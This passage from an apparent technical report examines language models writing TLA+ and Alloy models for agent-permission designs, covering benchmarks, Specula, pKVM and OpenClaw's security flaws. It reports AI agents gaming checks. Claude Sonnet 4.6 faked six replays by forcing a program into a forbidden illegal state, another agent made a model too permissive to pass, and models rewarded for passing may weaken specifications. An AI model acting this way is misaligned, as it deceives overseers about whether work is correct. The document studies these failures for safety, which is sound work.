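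The study's headline results, 26.6 percent for valid grammar and 8.6 percent for passing TLC, come from different prompts. The 26.6 percent came from a prompt with three worked examples, and no answer to that prompt passed TLC. The 8.6 percent came from a prompt that also guided the language model through the parts of a TLA+ file, and 24.9 percent of the answers to it had valid grammar. The zero pass rate reflects faults in the test setup, such as missing modules and clashing directories, so the comparison can't show that guidance was necessary. Both headline figures are averages over only the open-weight language models, whose results varied widely. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 passed TLC on 54 percent of the tasks with the guided prompt.

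All these figures are probably outdated estimates of what the best systems can do. Bisharat and colleagues ran the TLA+-Bench tests in June and July 2026, but on language models from 2025 or earlier, and nobody seems to have published scores for the stronger ones released since. By the end of October, four language models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, had reached 100 percent on Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026), a leaderboard for machine-checked mathematical proofs. That progress may not carry over fully to writing formal models, because a proof checker can confirm that a proof is right, but no program can confirm that a formal model matches what someone meant by a prose description.

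### From code to TLA+

The group behind Specula also built a benchmark for modelling code. Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SysMoBench*, chose eleven real systems, ranging from a lock of about 200 lines to ZooKeeper's leader election, which has more than 5,000. Each task lists the actions to include and the details to leave out, so people have already made some of the hardest decisions. Scoring has four phases:

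1. **Syntax.** A parser checks the grammar. Only a formal model with a perfect score goes on to the other phases.
2. **Runtime.** TLC runs the formal model. The score is the share of its actions that occur without an error.
3. **Conformance.** The testers record traces of the real program and run trace validation. The score is the share of the program's actions that the formal model reproduces without a mismatch.
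4. **Invariants.** TLC checks properties that people have prepared in advance. A separate language model only adapts their variable names to the formal model, and the score is the share that hold.

The 2025 results are for the best of five runs, each with up to three rounds of corrections. All four language models tested did well on the simplest lock. When they worked directly from the Raft code in etcd, a widely used data store, only Claude Sonnet 4 produced a formal model that reached the last two phases, where it scored 8 percent on conformance and 69 percent on invariants. The invariant score is less impressive than it looks, because a formal model that does very little has few chances to break an invariant.

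In May 2026 the team reported that it had rerun the benchmark with eleven newer language models, in an article for SIGOPS, a professional group for operating systems researchers. Syntax scores were now close to 100 percent, but the leading language models averaged only about 46 percent on conformance and 41 percent on invariants. Invariant scores ranged from 16 percent for the weakest model to 81 percent for Gemini 3.1.

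The conformance scores from the two years aren't directly comparable because the team changed the test. It now splits each trace into single steps, consisting of the state before, the action, and the state after, and has TLC check each step separately. An early mismatch no longer hides the rest of the trace, the way it did at MongoDB.

### How a textbook pattern replaced the real system

The mistakes behind the low scores occur because the language models reproduce a published protocol instead of modeling the particular code. When the team asked Claude for a TLA+ model of etcd's Raft code, it produced a polished model that was essentially the one printed in the original Raft paper, with little specific to etcd. The SIGOPS article traces two such errors in Claude Sonnet's model of leader election in ZooKeeper, a service that helps programs on many machines coordinate.

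ZooKeeper's servers elect a leader by exchanging votes, and they may change their votes from one round to the next. Each server keeps a table with one entry per sender, so a new vote from server C overwrites C's old one. Claude Sonnet wrote this instead:

```
recvVotes' = recvVotes \union {newVote}
```

This line adds the new vote to a set and keeps the old one. Many textbook models collect votes this way, but here the set can contain two votes from C, so a later step that counts votes may count C twice. The formal model can then reach states that the real system never enters.

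The second error removes states that the real system enters all the time. Suppose a server in round 1 receives a message from round 2. ZooKeeper moves the server to round 2 and then processes the message. In Claude Sonnet's version, a server can process a message only if the message's round is no later than its own, so the server can't process this message or catch up.

An agent runtime might store only the user's latest decision about each tool, while the formal model collects all of them. If the user changed an approval to a refusal, the formal model would still contain the approval. The checker might then report a flaw that doesn't exist, and an engineer could find the mistake by reading the counterexample. A step missing from the formal model is more dangerous because it can let the check pass despite a real flaw. Agent runtimes have no standard textbook model for a language model to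 reproduce, but it could still fill gaps in a prose design with the usual behaviour of older access-control systems.

Formal models of much simpler code have a similar problem. In *Can Large Language Models Model Programs Formally?*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested language models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 on 400 short Python programs. Within three tries, the best language model wrote TLA+ that TLC could run for 66 percent of the programs. But the highest average similarity score was only about 50 percent, meaning that on average about half of the states in a hand-checked reference model were missing. Rewriting the Python beforehand as an explicit sequence of states and steps raised the average similarity across all the language models from 34 to 54 percent, although slightly fewer of the TLA+ models ran.

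### Alloy and small designs

The published results for Alloy are much worse than those for TLA+. In the SysMoBench paper, Cheng and colleagues gave four language models three attempts each to write an Alloy model of the simple lock. Only GPT-5 produced one with valid grammar, and it scored zero in the runtime phase. All four had written good TLA+ models of the same lock.

The same language models were far better at repairing small Alloy models. Of 38 faulty models, Claude Sonnet 4 repaired all of them, GPT-5 repaired 30, Gemini 2.5 Pro 14, and DeepSeek-R1 5. A faulty file already shows what valid Alloy looks like, so including a working example in the prompt might also help language models write new Alloy models.

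Small designs described in prose also gave good results in PAT, another model-checking language, although no language model wrote a valid PAT model of the lock from code. The team reran an existing benchmark of river-crossing puzzles and simple workflows, in which the language model reads a prose description and then corrects its own errors. Claude Sonnet 4 passed every check on 81 percent of the tasks. The benchmark's formal models have a median length of 45 lines, and a first model of an agent's permissions may be no longer than that. This result is the most encouraging evidence for writing formal models from prose, although puzzles are more precisely worded than most design documents.

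### How Specula uses the code as a source of corrections

Specula gives coding agents a fixed procedure for modelling a program. Cheng and colleagues ran it mainly with Claude Opus 4.8. The agents start by collecting invariants from the program's code, tests, documentation and bug reports, and must cite a source for each one. An agent can later change an invariant only if it has evidence that the original was wrong, so it can't easily remove a violation by weakening the invariant.

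Next, the agents write a TLA+ model, add logging to the program, and run trace validation. An agent could pass this test alone by writing a formal model that allows everything, since such a model matches any trace. One agent made its model too permissive when modeling Kudu, a database that uses Raft to keep copies of a log on several servers. To make a trace fit, it let a server replace the end of its log with whatever a leader's message contained. The trace passed, but an old message that arrived late could now erase an entry the servers had already committed. TLC caught the mistake because the change violated the invariant that servers never disagree about committed entries. In the correct repair, a server removes entries only if they conflict with the leader's.

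Trace validation catches formal models that allow too few behaviors, and checking the invariants catches those that allow too many. A reported violation may still come from a mistake in the formal model or the invariant, so an agent tries to reproduce the counterexample in the real program. It may call the program's public functions, simulate crashes and add delays to control the timing, but it may not force the program into an illegal state. Just under half of the violations that reached this stage were real bugs. Almost all the others came from mistakes in the formal model or its invariants, which the agents used the evidence to correct.

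Specula found 249 bugs in 48 systems, 207 of them new. TLC found 200, and the agents noticed the rest while reading and modelling the code. Cheng and colleagues reported 89 bugs to the developers, who have confirmed 68 and fixed 24. Four projects account for 46 of the confirmed bugs. Checking a typical system took under four hours and cost $57.

Cheng and colleagues list deadlocks, lost data, crashes and loss of service as the serious consequences of the bugs, but not unauthorised access. Still, some of the bugs resemble flaws that an agent system could have. In SONiC, an operating system for network switches, one component tells others when a backup group starts but not when it shuts down, so they keep relying on a group that no longer exists. An agent runtime would have the same flaw if it told its tools when permissions were granted but not when they were withdrawn.

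Cheng and colleagues compared Specula with Claude Code, an ordinary coding agent, on five of the systems, using the same language model for both. Specula found 62 bugs, Claude Code found 2, and Claude Code with the official TLA+ tools found 3. But Specula cost roughly 5 to 37 times as much as Claude Code alone, and nobody tested how many bugs Claude Code would find with an equal budget.

Specula also depends on a language model that follows the procedure. It found 10 of the 62 bugs with the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.6 also faked six replays by putting the running program into an illegal state, which the instructions forbid.

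### A trial on Android's hypervisor

The field result closest to agent permissions comes from pKVM, Android's hypervisor, which runs several virtual machines on one device and keeps their memory separate. *Ghost in the Android Shell* (Memarian, Simner and colleagues, 2025) presents a specification of pKVM that serves as a test oracle, a program that checks during a test whether the system behaved correctly. In *Combining Agentic AI and Lightweight Formal Methods To Find Bugs* (Katsura, Memarian and Sewell, 2026), an agent based on OpenAI's Codex wrote and refined such specifications for a recent version of pKVM. The specifications are written in C, like the hypervisor, rather than in TLA+.

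The agent found four substantial, previously unknown bugs. Some broke the rules on which part of the system owns each page of memory, and some could leak a virtual machine's memory or corrupt the hypervisor's own. Every bug the agent called serious was real. The work took less than a month of human time and a ChatGPT Pro subscription.

The result is more relevant to an agent runtime than most of Specula's bugs because page ownership is a permission rule and a leak from one virtual machine's memory is a boundary flaw. However, Katsura and colleagues describe it as preliminary, and it comes from a hypervisor that already had a specification framework written by experts. A team starting from scratch would have neither the hypervisor nor the framework.

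### Why low scores and real bugs are compatible

One reason is that the field trials allow repeated correction. The agents in Specula had to repair the TLA+ model for each of the 48 systems. They also revised the invariants for 36 and corrected the logging for 33. Specula would have failed on every system if it had been judged only on whether its first drafts matched the code exactly.

Repeating an attempt without feedback would help much less, because some tasks are much harder than others, so the chances of success on each attempt aren't independent. If they were, a language model with a 16 percent chance on each attempt at a task would have an 83 percent chance of at least one correct answer in ten attempts. In TLA+-Bench, the best language model solved 16 of the 100 tasks, and all the models between them solved only 19. The team would also have to recognise the correct answer among the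 attempts.

The standard of success also differs. TLA+-Bench rejects an answer for a single wrong name, but a formal model can be wrong in many places and still lead to a real bug. Even the low-scoring formal models in the 2025 SysMoBench tests reproduced known bugs in five systems. Replay filters out the false leads, so they only waste time.

This difference matters for permissions because neither field trial measured how many bugs the agents missed. An imperfect formal model may be well worth having if a team wants to find flaws in a design, but relying on a clean result, such as "no agent can ever get `admin`", requires a model that is right in every detail affecting that invariant. The benchmarks' strict standard is closer to that requirement, and the evidence that language models can meet it is much weaker.

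### What disappears when there is no code

Most of Specula's corrections come from a program that already runs. The table compares the feedback available to a language model in each situation.

| Possible mistake | With existing code | From a prose design |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid grammar | The parser reports it | The parser reports it |
| Runtime error or deadlock | TLC reports it | TLC reports it |
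| Step that should not be possible | TLC may return a counterexample, and replay tests whether it is real | TLC may return a counterexample, but a person has to judge it |
| Missing step | Trace validation can expose it | No automatic check against the real system |
| Wrong invariant | Code, tests and bug reports can contradict it | Only documents and the designers can contradict it |

The sources of the invariants show how much is lost. About 87 percent of Specula's invariants cite code or comments, 74 percent cite bug reports and similar discussions, and 43 percent cite earlier fixes or tests. Only 20 percent cite documentation or published literature, which is the kind of source a team has at the design stage. (The figures add up to more than 100 percent because an invariant can have several sources.)

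The remaining feedback may not be enough for a large system. On five systems, the official TLA+ tools raised Claude Code's overall score on SysMoBench's measures only from 81 to 82 percent, while Specula reached 100 percent. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the agents already knew TLA+ well enough but lacked feedback from running code. The PAT results suggest that small designs need less of this feedback.

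In the pairing design, the prose rule let anyone who holds "pair" approve any pending request, and TLC found that B could get "admin". Suppose a language model wrote the TLA+ and is given this counterexample with an instruction to make the check pass. It might treat the counterexample as a mistake in its TLA+ and add a line to `Approve` that excludes requests for "admin". TLC would then report no error, but a programmer who follows the unchanged prose rule would still build the original flaw.

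If the code already existed, trace validation could expose this mistake. A recorded run in which A approved a request for "admin" would contradict the new line, and the agents would have to treat the counterexample as a possible bug in the program. A language model working only from prose can't tell whether it has corrected its own misreading or changed the design. TraceFix avoids this problem because its agents receive the repaired steps as their instructions. A team that builds a runtime from a prose design would have to update the prose after every repair and have its designers approve the change.

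A small prototype could provide some of the missing feedback. The permission check is usually a short function, so a team could write it early, record some traces, and compare them with the formal model. The comparison would be weaker if the same language model wrote both the function and the formal model from the same description, because both could contain the same misreading.

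## How to tell whether a machine-written model says what was meant

A language model that misreads a design can still write TLA+ that passes its check, because TLC checks the formal model against a property, not against what the designers meant. "No error" may mean that the design is safe, that the property is too weak, or that the formal model never reaches the dangerous situation.

### Three one-line changes that pass

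In the original pairing design, anyone who holds "pair" can approve any request, so B can get "admin". Each of these changes removes the reported violation:

| Change | States | Why the invariant holds |
|---|---|---|
| Add `r \in held[q]` to `Approve` | 24 | An approver can grant only what it holds. |
| Replace the invariant with `"admin" \in held["Owner"]` | 54 | The Owner is always an admin. In 30 of the states, so is an agent. |
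| Add `<<p, r>> \in pending` to `Request` | 1 | An agent can request only what it has already requested, so nobody can make the first request. |

Only the first change repairs the design. The second comes from confusing "only the Owner is an admin" with "the Owner is an admin". The third is an easy mistake to make when trying to forbid duplicate requests, by typing `\in` instead of `\notin`. TLC would normally report a deadlock in the third case, unless the team has turned off deadlock checking or the model allows a step in which nothing changes.

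The third case is an example of vacuity, in which a property holds for a reason unrelated to what its author wanted to establish. Some of the passing answers that Bisharat and colleagues collected were also vacuous, because they never left their starting state. In Alloy, the problem arises when a specification's constraints contradict one another. No instance satisfies them, so the analyzer can't find a counterexample to any assertion. Heaven and Russo warned in *Enhancing the Alloy Analyzer with Patterns of Analysis* that the analyzer's feedback can mislead in such cases.

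### Tests that a program can run

Vacuity detection replaces part of a property with something stricter and runs the check again. Suppose the property is "whenever an agent uses a permission, it holds that permission". The stricter version is "no agent ever uses a permission". If that passes too, the original property passed only because no agent in the formal model ever uses a permission. An engineer still has to judge each warning, because a safe design should make some situations impossible. For example, "any agent that holds `admin` got it from the Owner" is vacuous in the repaired design because no agent can hold `admin`, as intended.

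Reachability checks, such as the earlier test of whether B can obtain "pair", show whether the formal model allows what it should. B should also be able to *request* "admin", since an invariant against bad approvals means little if no agent can request one. These checks expose the impossible request but not the weak invariant, because weakening an invariant doesn't change the steps agents can take.

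A negative model, which is a copy of the design with a known flaw put back in, exposes both the weak invariant and the impossible request. The engineer runs the check on this copy and confirms that it reports the flaw. With `r \in held[q]` removed, a sound check returns the two-step run in which B gets "admin". With the weak invariant or the impossible request, the flawed copy passes too, so a pass on the real design is no evidence that it is safe. The developers of OpenClaw, an open-source agent runtime, keep negative models beside their ordinary ones.

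Mutation produces such flawed copies automatically, by making one small edit at a time. Deleting each condition of the repaired `Approve` in turn gives:

| Deleted condition | Result |
|---|---|
| `r \in held[q]` | Violation after two steps |
| `<<p, r>> \in pending` | 32 states, no error |
| `"pair" \in held[q]` | 24 states, no error |

The second result points to a missing property, because A can now give B "pair" without any request and nothing in the specification forbids it. The third result doesn't point to a problem, because the deleted line made no difference. Such a change is called an equivalent mutant. "Pair" is the only permission an agent can ever hold here, so an agent that holds what it is granting must hold "pair". The deleted line would matter if the team added a third permission.

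Planted errors can also show how little a set of tests detects. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (Habib, Zhang and Haider, 2026) describes an earlier system by the same researchers that ran five structural tests on machine-extracted access rules. One test looked for rules that both allow and deny the same access. The researchers planted errors of meaning, such as a rule that opens a patient's whole record when the source sentence allows only the medical identifier. The five tests caught 9.2 percent of these errors.

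### Examples in Alloy

The Alloy Analyzer can generate instances that satisfy a specification, and an engineer can look through them for anything odd. The engineer has to notice a wrong instance if the specification allows too much. Jovanovic and Sullivan (2024) point out in *Right or Wrong* that when a specification allows too little, the engineer has to notice that a legitimate instance is missing from a set that may contain hundreds.

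It may be easier to write the examples before the specification. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, Cunha and Macedo (2025) had GPT-5 write small Alloy instances directly from 43 prose requirements. For each requirement, it wrote some instances that the requirement should allow and some that it should exclude. When the prompt included several worked examples, 247 of 258 instances were valid, compared with 118 when it included none. Cunha and Macedo then ran the instances against thousands of wrong specifications that students had written. One instance of each kind per requirement missed 38 percent of the wrong specifications on average, and five of each kind missed 6.4 percent.

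The 6.4 percent figure makes the results look somewhat better than they are, because it covers only the 35 requirements for which every instance was valid. Cunha and Macedo could identify those requirements because they had the correct answers, which a team designing a new runtime would not have. GPT-5 also repeated a misreading that was common among the students. For the requirement that a professor cannot teach colleagues, the official answer defines colleagues as professors who teach a course together, but GPT-5 took the word to mean any other professor. If a specification contains the same misreading as its tests, it will pass them.

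### Comparing two versions, and translating back

Asking a language model for several formal versions and taking the most common one doesn't reliably remove mistakes that several versions share. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a language model formalised a short programming task 30 times. Eight versions shared one mistake and only five were correct, so taking the most common version would have meant choosing a wrong one.

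One way to check is to have the language model write each specification in two artificial languages, designed so that it can't copy a formula's structure from one to the other. The specification is accepted only if a solver proves the two versions equivalent. On two sets of programming tasks, the share of accepted specifications that were correct was 12.0 and 42.9 percent higher than with the best alternative method. Each specification covered a single function. Comparing two TLA+ models is harder, though TLC can search small ones for a step that only one of them allows.

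A disagreement is useful even if nobody knows which version is right. If one version of the pairing rule lets A approve its own request and the other doesn't, the prose was probably ambiguous, and the designers have a specific question to answer. Dai and colleagues found an ambiguous task description this way.

Another way to check a specification is to translate it back into prose. In *claimcheck* (2026), by Amster, Baker and colleagues, one language model describes a formal specification in English without access to the original requirement, and a second compares the description with the requirement. In one example, the requirement was to remove the first element of an array, but the specification removed the last, and the blind description made the error obvious. The share of defective specifications that the tool caught was 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points lower when the first model had access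 to the requirement.

Amster and colleagues tested the tool on 3,234 pairs of requirements and specifications in four formal languages, which did not include TLA+ or Alloy. All 182 defective pairs in Dafny, one of the four languages, still passed verification. The researchers scored performance by averaging the share of faithful specifications accepted and the share of defective ones flagged. The tool scored 88 to 93 percent, and a single language model given the same guidance and shown both the requirement and the specification scored 83 to 89 percent.

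Most of that gain came from fewer false alarms. In Lean, the tool flagged 88.4 percent of the defective statements, while the single language model flagged 95.9 percent. Missing more defects to avoid false alarms would be a bad choice for permission rules, where a missed defect usually does more harm than a false alarm. In a variant whose judge also saw the formal text, the advantage almost disappeared with the strongest judge.

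Habib and colleagues ran a test that is closer to agent permissions. Their newer system turned 714 sentences from software requirements into access rules and got 31 of them wrong. Back-translation flagged about 75 sentences (10.5 percent) for human review, including 26 of the 31 errors, and missed the other five. Palumbo and colleagues also use blind back-translation, for an airline agent's rules. Their last test checks whether the rules agree with a language model's reading of the policy, and they acknowledge that this doesn't establish correctness against a specification written by a person.

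### How well people write and read specifications

Jovanovic and Sullivan analysed nearly 98,000 submissions by people learning Alloy. Only 25.4 percent were correct, while 45.3 percent compiled but meant the wrong thing. The rest didn't compile. Learners eventually solved about two-thirds of the exercises they attempted, but the website told them after each try whether it was correct and gave them a counterexample if it wasn't.

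Some of the learners' mistakes would be serious in a permission rule. Many forgot how a condition behaves when a set is empty. A rule with this mistake, such as "allow the action if everyone on its approver list has agreed", allows any action whose list is empty. Another learner left "always" out of a rule that no protected file is in the trash, so the rule applied only to the first state.

Experts make similar errors. In *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues tested 158 students and 29 researchers on temporal logic. Both groups made mistakes, most often when translating English into logic. The study began after a speaker made an error explaining the logic at a research talk, and neither he nor the audience noticed.

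*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), by Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, is the most relevant study of checking by reading. Eighty-six Python programmers each judged up to ten machine-written assertions about short functions. They accepted 74 percent of the correct assertions but rejected only 49 percent of the incorrect ones. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 either way, and more experienced programmers did no better. For one function, 92 percent accepted the correct assertion and only 10 percent rejected the incorrect one.

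Plain-English explanations didn't help overall, even when they were accurate. Incomplete explanations were worse than accurate ones and made people more confident than no explanation did. This is a problem for any plan to have a language model write TLA+ and explain it to a reviewer. It is less of a problem for blind back-translation, where the reviewer compares two English texts, but nobody seems to have tested people on that task with permission rules.

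Kaufman and Murali used Python assertions from older GPT models, and half of the assertions were wrong by design, so the exact rates may not transfer to TLA+. Still, their result makes the ratings in *SpecSyn* (2026) look like weaker evidence. In that study, 17 trained graduate students rated machine-written specifications about as highly as reference ones. Such ratings measure how good a specification looks, and the programmers' confidence in Kaufman and Murali's study had no significant relation to whether they were right.

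In a follow-up with ten programmers, those who decided an assertion was wrong had usually worked through a specific case in which it failed. A model checker can generate such cases automatically. Showing reviewers short runs of the model and asking whether each should be possible therefore seems better than showing them formulas.

### When passing is the goal

The risk is greater if one language model writes both the formal model and the property and is rewarded when the check passes. All three changes to the pairing design would earn the same reward, although two leave the flaw in place. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) gives a smaller example, in which reversing a ">" sign changes what a formula means but not the solver's verdict.

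A language model rewarded for verified code will learn to weaken the specification unless something prevents it. Amster and colleagues cite AlphaVerus, a system that generates verified programs and guards against this by trying to satisfy each specification with a trivial program. Nobody seems to have measured how often language models weaken specifications written in TLA+.

Weak properties also appear in ordinary use. Hillel Wayne, in *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications* (March 2026), examines a machine-written Alloy file from a public project. Its rule allows an import if the data is signed or the policy accepts unsigned data. One of its assertions is that the import is not allowed if neither is true. That only restates the rule, so it can't fail. The file also didn't compile, so evidently nobody had run it. Wayne reports seeing such properties in almost every machine-written specification,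 though he thinks experts get better ones from the same tools.

One safeguard, used in Specula, is to settle the properties before the language model starts on the formal model, and to require evidence for any later change. Another is to base the reward on more than a pass, by also requiring that the intended behaviours be reachable and that negative models fail. The negative models should stay hidden from the language model. If it can see that the test is B getting "admin", it could write an invariant that mentions only B, which would pass the test but miss the case where A approves itself.

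### What a person still has to decide

Software can run all of these tests, and a language model can draft the properties, the mutants and the translations. Wayne's newsletter, Computer Things, reports that language models translate a property into TLA+ well once someone has described it precisely, but that description depends on choices that TLC can't make.

The designers have to decide whom to trust, which outcomes to forbid, and what an attacker can do. Leaving the Owner out of `Next` was a decision to trust the Owner, and a team worried about a stolen Owner account would decide differently. A forbidden outcome might be an agent regaining a permission that the Owner withdrew. A program can list the tools an agent has, but someone must choose whether the model should include an attacker who controls a web page, a tool server or another agent.

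Stronger language models might make much of this checking unnecessary by translating more accurately and asking designers better questions, and recent results support this view. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, had language models translate 227 statements from mathematics textbooks into Lean. GPT-5.2, acting as the judge, accepted 21 percent of its own translations, compared with 83 percent of GPT-6 Astra's and 83 percent of Claude Opus 5.5's. A closer review classed only 4 of the newer models' 54 rejected translations as real errors. Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the reviewers, so it was partly judging its own work, but that can't explain such a large improvement. *Intent Formalization* (2026) also concludes, from an older comparison, that more capable models write better specifications.

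Language models can sometimes find the right property unaided. In *An AI wrote its own TLA+ invariant*, Baris Erdem describes giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 a small program that uses etcd and recordings of four runs, but no properties to check. The model wrote an invariant that a client should not receive old data after its lease has been revoked, and TLC found a six-step violation that matched an unfixed bug. Erdem had written the program to reproduce that bug, so the recordings already contained the failure. He says that this is one case and that a careful person would have caught the problem from the same recordings.

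A better translator can recover the meaning of a textbook theorem, which is usually settled, but a permission rule may have no settled meaning until somebody chooses one. For example, a strong language model might well ask whether a withdrawn permission should stay withdrawn, a question many designers wouldn't have thought of. But the designers have to choose the answer, and if the language model guesses instead of asking, the check could pass whichever answer it picks.

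## Models and security flaws in agent software already in use

Few teams have published an account of modelling an agent system before coding it. Mirzenco (2026) gives one in *Specifying a multimodal AI orchestrator in TLA+ before implementation*, a message to a forum for TLA+ users. OpenClaw's developers have described TLA+ models of their agent runtime, and researchers have reported hundreds of security flaws in the same software, so one can ask which of those flaws a design model could have revealed.

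### An orchestrator modelled before its code

Mirzenco's team built an orchestrator that generates images, video and other content from a user's request and uploaded private pictures. It also searches internal databases and the web. It depends on several outside AI services, any of which may be slow, time out or return malformed data. The team worried about jobs that stop halfway, for example when a user pays for a video that never arrives.

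The team wrote one TLA+ specification for the backend, for which TLC explored about 58,000 states, and another for the user interface, with about 30,000. Neither describes how an AI service works. A service can return any result from a fixed list, such as success or a timeout, much as the agents in the pairing design could take any permitted step. TLC found three flaws:

- The orchestrator could reset a video task to "idle" while the task was still running, and so start a duplicate.
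- With a limit of one or two retries the system worked, but with three it silently dropped the finished video. The page still loaded, and the user would have paid for nothing.
- Internal storage identifiers could end up in the text sent to an outside AI model.

The leaked identifiers are a boundary flaw, a kind of error that doesn't appear in the industrial reports on databases and networks. A check limited to two retries would have missed the retry error, which shows how much the choice of bound can matter. Mirzenco thinks all three flaws would have stayed hidden until production. This is plausible for the duplicate task, which depends on timing, but an ordinary test with a limit of three retries could have caught the retry error.

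Later in the same discussion, Mirzenco says that a human architect wrote the specifications, using AI tools to help draft and update them. The architect and the team worked out the properties themselves. AI coding agents then wrote the program from the finished specifications.

Mirzenco reports no logic failures in three months of use. When a misconfigured search service went down, the orchestrator bypassed it and still delivered the main result. But this is the builder's own account, with no traffic figures and no comparison with a similar system built without a model. When Markus Kuppe asked, Mirzenco said the specification wasn't public. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the flaws came from a design the team would have built or from mistakes in an early draft of the model.

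### OpenClaw's published claims

OpenClaw connects a language model to a user's files, shell, browser and messaging accounts. Its central server, the gateway, authenticates connections and passes requests between the other parts. Commands run on "nodes", which are processes on the user's machines.

OpenClaw's documentation page *Formal verification (security models)* lists 18 checks that should pass and 17 negative models that should fail. The checks cover command approvals, pairing requests, the separation of chat sessions, which messages may trigger a command, and the gateway's exposure to a network.

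One claim concerns people who message the agent for the first time. The owner has to approve each of them, and the runtime limits how many requests can wait on a channel, such as Telegram. The claim is that the number never exceeds this limit, even when requests overlap. For this to hold, the runtime must count the waiting requests and add the new one in a single indivisible step. The negative model splits the counting from the adding. Suppose the limit is three and two requests are already waiting:

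| Step | Requests waiting |
|---|---|
| The runtime counts the list for newcomer X and finds room | 2 |
| The runtime counts the list for newcomer Y and finds room | 2 |
| The runtime adds X | 3 |
| The runtime adds Y | 4 |

Another claim covers running a command on a node, which OpenClaw calls its highest-risk capability. The command must be on an allowlist, and the node must have declared that it offers the command. If the owner has turned approvals on, a person must also approve the command live. Each approval comes with a token to prevent replay. The matching negative model presumably lets an approval be reused.

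OpenClaw acknowledges the limits of these models. They are separate from the TypeScript code and may drift from it, TLC checks only the states it explores, and some claims assume that the owner has configured the software correctly. Nothing reruns the models automatically when the main code changes.

Nobody outside the project can currently repeat the checks, so the evidence for the claims is the project's own description of the models. In July 2026 OpenClaw noted that GitHub returned "Repository not found" for the models. In October the documentation still described the repository as not publicly reachable, and the developers had removed the instructions for running it.

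### The models came after the code

*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) dates the software's first release, under the name Clawdbot, to November 2025. The project started its page about the models on 26 January 2026. The first draft listed overlapping pairing requests as still to be modeled, and the page's history shows that those models were added the next day.

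According to the README of the model repository *clawdbot-formal-models*, by vignesh07, a script copies the names and groupings of tools from the existing source code. The developers planned a job that would raise an alarm if the copy no longer matched the code. This simple conformance check keeps the list of tools up to date, but it wouldn't detect a change in the steps the code takes.

OpenClaw's models are therefore a regression suite, as the project calls them, rather than an example of checking a design before building it. However, they predate most of the public record of flaws, which begins on 31 January.

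One claim has since changed in substance. The January page described direct-message sessions as isolated by default. By October, it described the default as a single session shared across one owner's direct messages, with separate sessions as an option, but the checks listed beside the claim had the same names. Either the software's default changed or the original claim was wrong. The default matters when several people message one agent, because in a shared session one person's conversation could influence the replies to another. OpenClaw recommends separate sessions in that case. A model can't be used to determine which default is right, and somebody has to update its invariant when that decision changes.

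### The record of reported flaws

Suwansathit and colleagues sorted 470 advisories (public notices of security flaws) issued between 31 January and 15 April 2026. Of these, 121 concern the gateway, 119 the adapters for messaging platforms, 77 the code that decides which commands may run, 69 the dispatch of tools, and 39 the sandbox. Much of their detailed analysis still uses a February snapshot of 190 advisories. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) reports that the total had reached 602 by 15 May.

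These are only the reports that the project accepted. OpenClaw says in its blog post *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public* that it had received 1,309 reports by the end of April, of which it published 535 and closed 746 as invalid. Of the 109 reports marked critical, it closed 95. According to the post, the maintainers judge each report against a document that states whom the software trusts and what it is expected to do. For example, plugins are expected to execute code, so a report that they can do so is not valid. A written safety specification was therefore useful in practice without a checker, although here the software's own developers decide what counts as a violation.

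Suwansathit and colleagues trace many of the flaws to a design that handled decisions about whom to trust separately in each layer, and often in each function, with no shared rule across them.

### The real pairing flaw

OpenClaw uses the word "pairing" for two procedures. One is for newcomers who message the agent, and the TLA+ claims cover it. The other connects new devices and gives each one a set of permissions called scopes. None of the published claims limits the scopes that an approver may grant to a device.

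The flaw in the simplified pairing design also occurred in real software. OSV's *CVE-2026-35639* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes how someone with only the pairing scope could approve a device that asked for more access than the approver held, up to administrator access. *PT-2026-30535*, an entry for the same flaw from the security company Positive Technologies, describes the repair. The runtime now passes the approver's scopes to the approval function, which rejects any request that exceeds them. This has the same effect as adding `r \in held[q]` to `Approve`.

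OpenClaw released that repair in version 2026.3.22 but had to fix the same flaw again in version 2026.3.28. OpenClaw also had a chat command for approving devices, which called the approval function without passing on the caller's scopes, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-33579* (2026). The function evidently allowed the request when it had no scopes to compare. The project's own notice, reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-HC5H-PMR3-3497* (2026), describes the command as having "reopened" the escalation.

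The simplified model exposes the original flaw in two steps. After the repair, the model would have passed the check even though the chat command was still unsafe, as with the forgotten approval page. To find the remaining flaw, an engineer would have to model each route as a separate step and notice that the chat route leaves out the scopes.

The approval function could have prevented the second flaw by refusing any call without the approver's scopes. A team could also log every approval with the approver's scopes and test the invariant on the log. Either measure takes little work compared with modelling every route into a large program.

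### Which flaws a design model could show

A sample of 20 OpenClaw flaws gives a rough idea of which flaws an abstract model could catch. Twelve come from individual advisory records, four from *Four New OpenClaw Vulnerabilities* (2026) by Cyera, a data security company, and four from Suwansathit and colleagues. The sorting below is an interpretation of those texts. Neither the project nor the researchers classify flaws this way, and another reader might sort a few differently. The sample also over-represents pairing and approvals, because OpenClaw's models deal with related rules, so its proportions don't represent the full record.

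| Kind of flaw | Number | Example | What a model needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing rule about permissions or separation | 11 | An approver grants more than it holds | The parties, their permissions and the steps that change them |
| Unsafe order of events | 3 | A script changes after its approval | Separate steps for checking and acting |
| Mismatch in interpretation | 4 | The policy check and the shell read a command differently | The rules by which each program reads the text |
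| Unsafe setting | 2 | A sandbox setting exposes the host's files | The setting and its effect on isolation |

#### Missing rules

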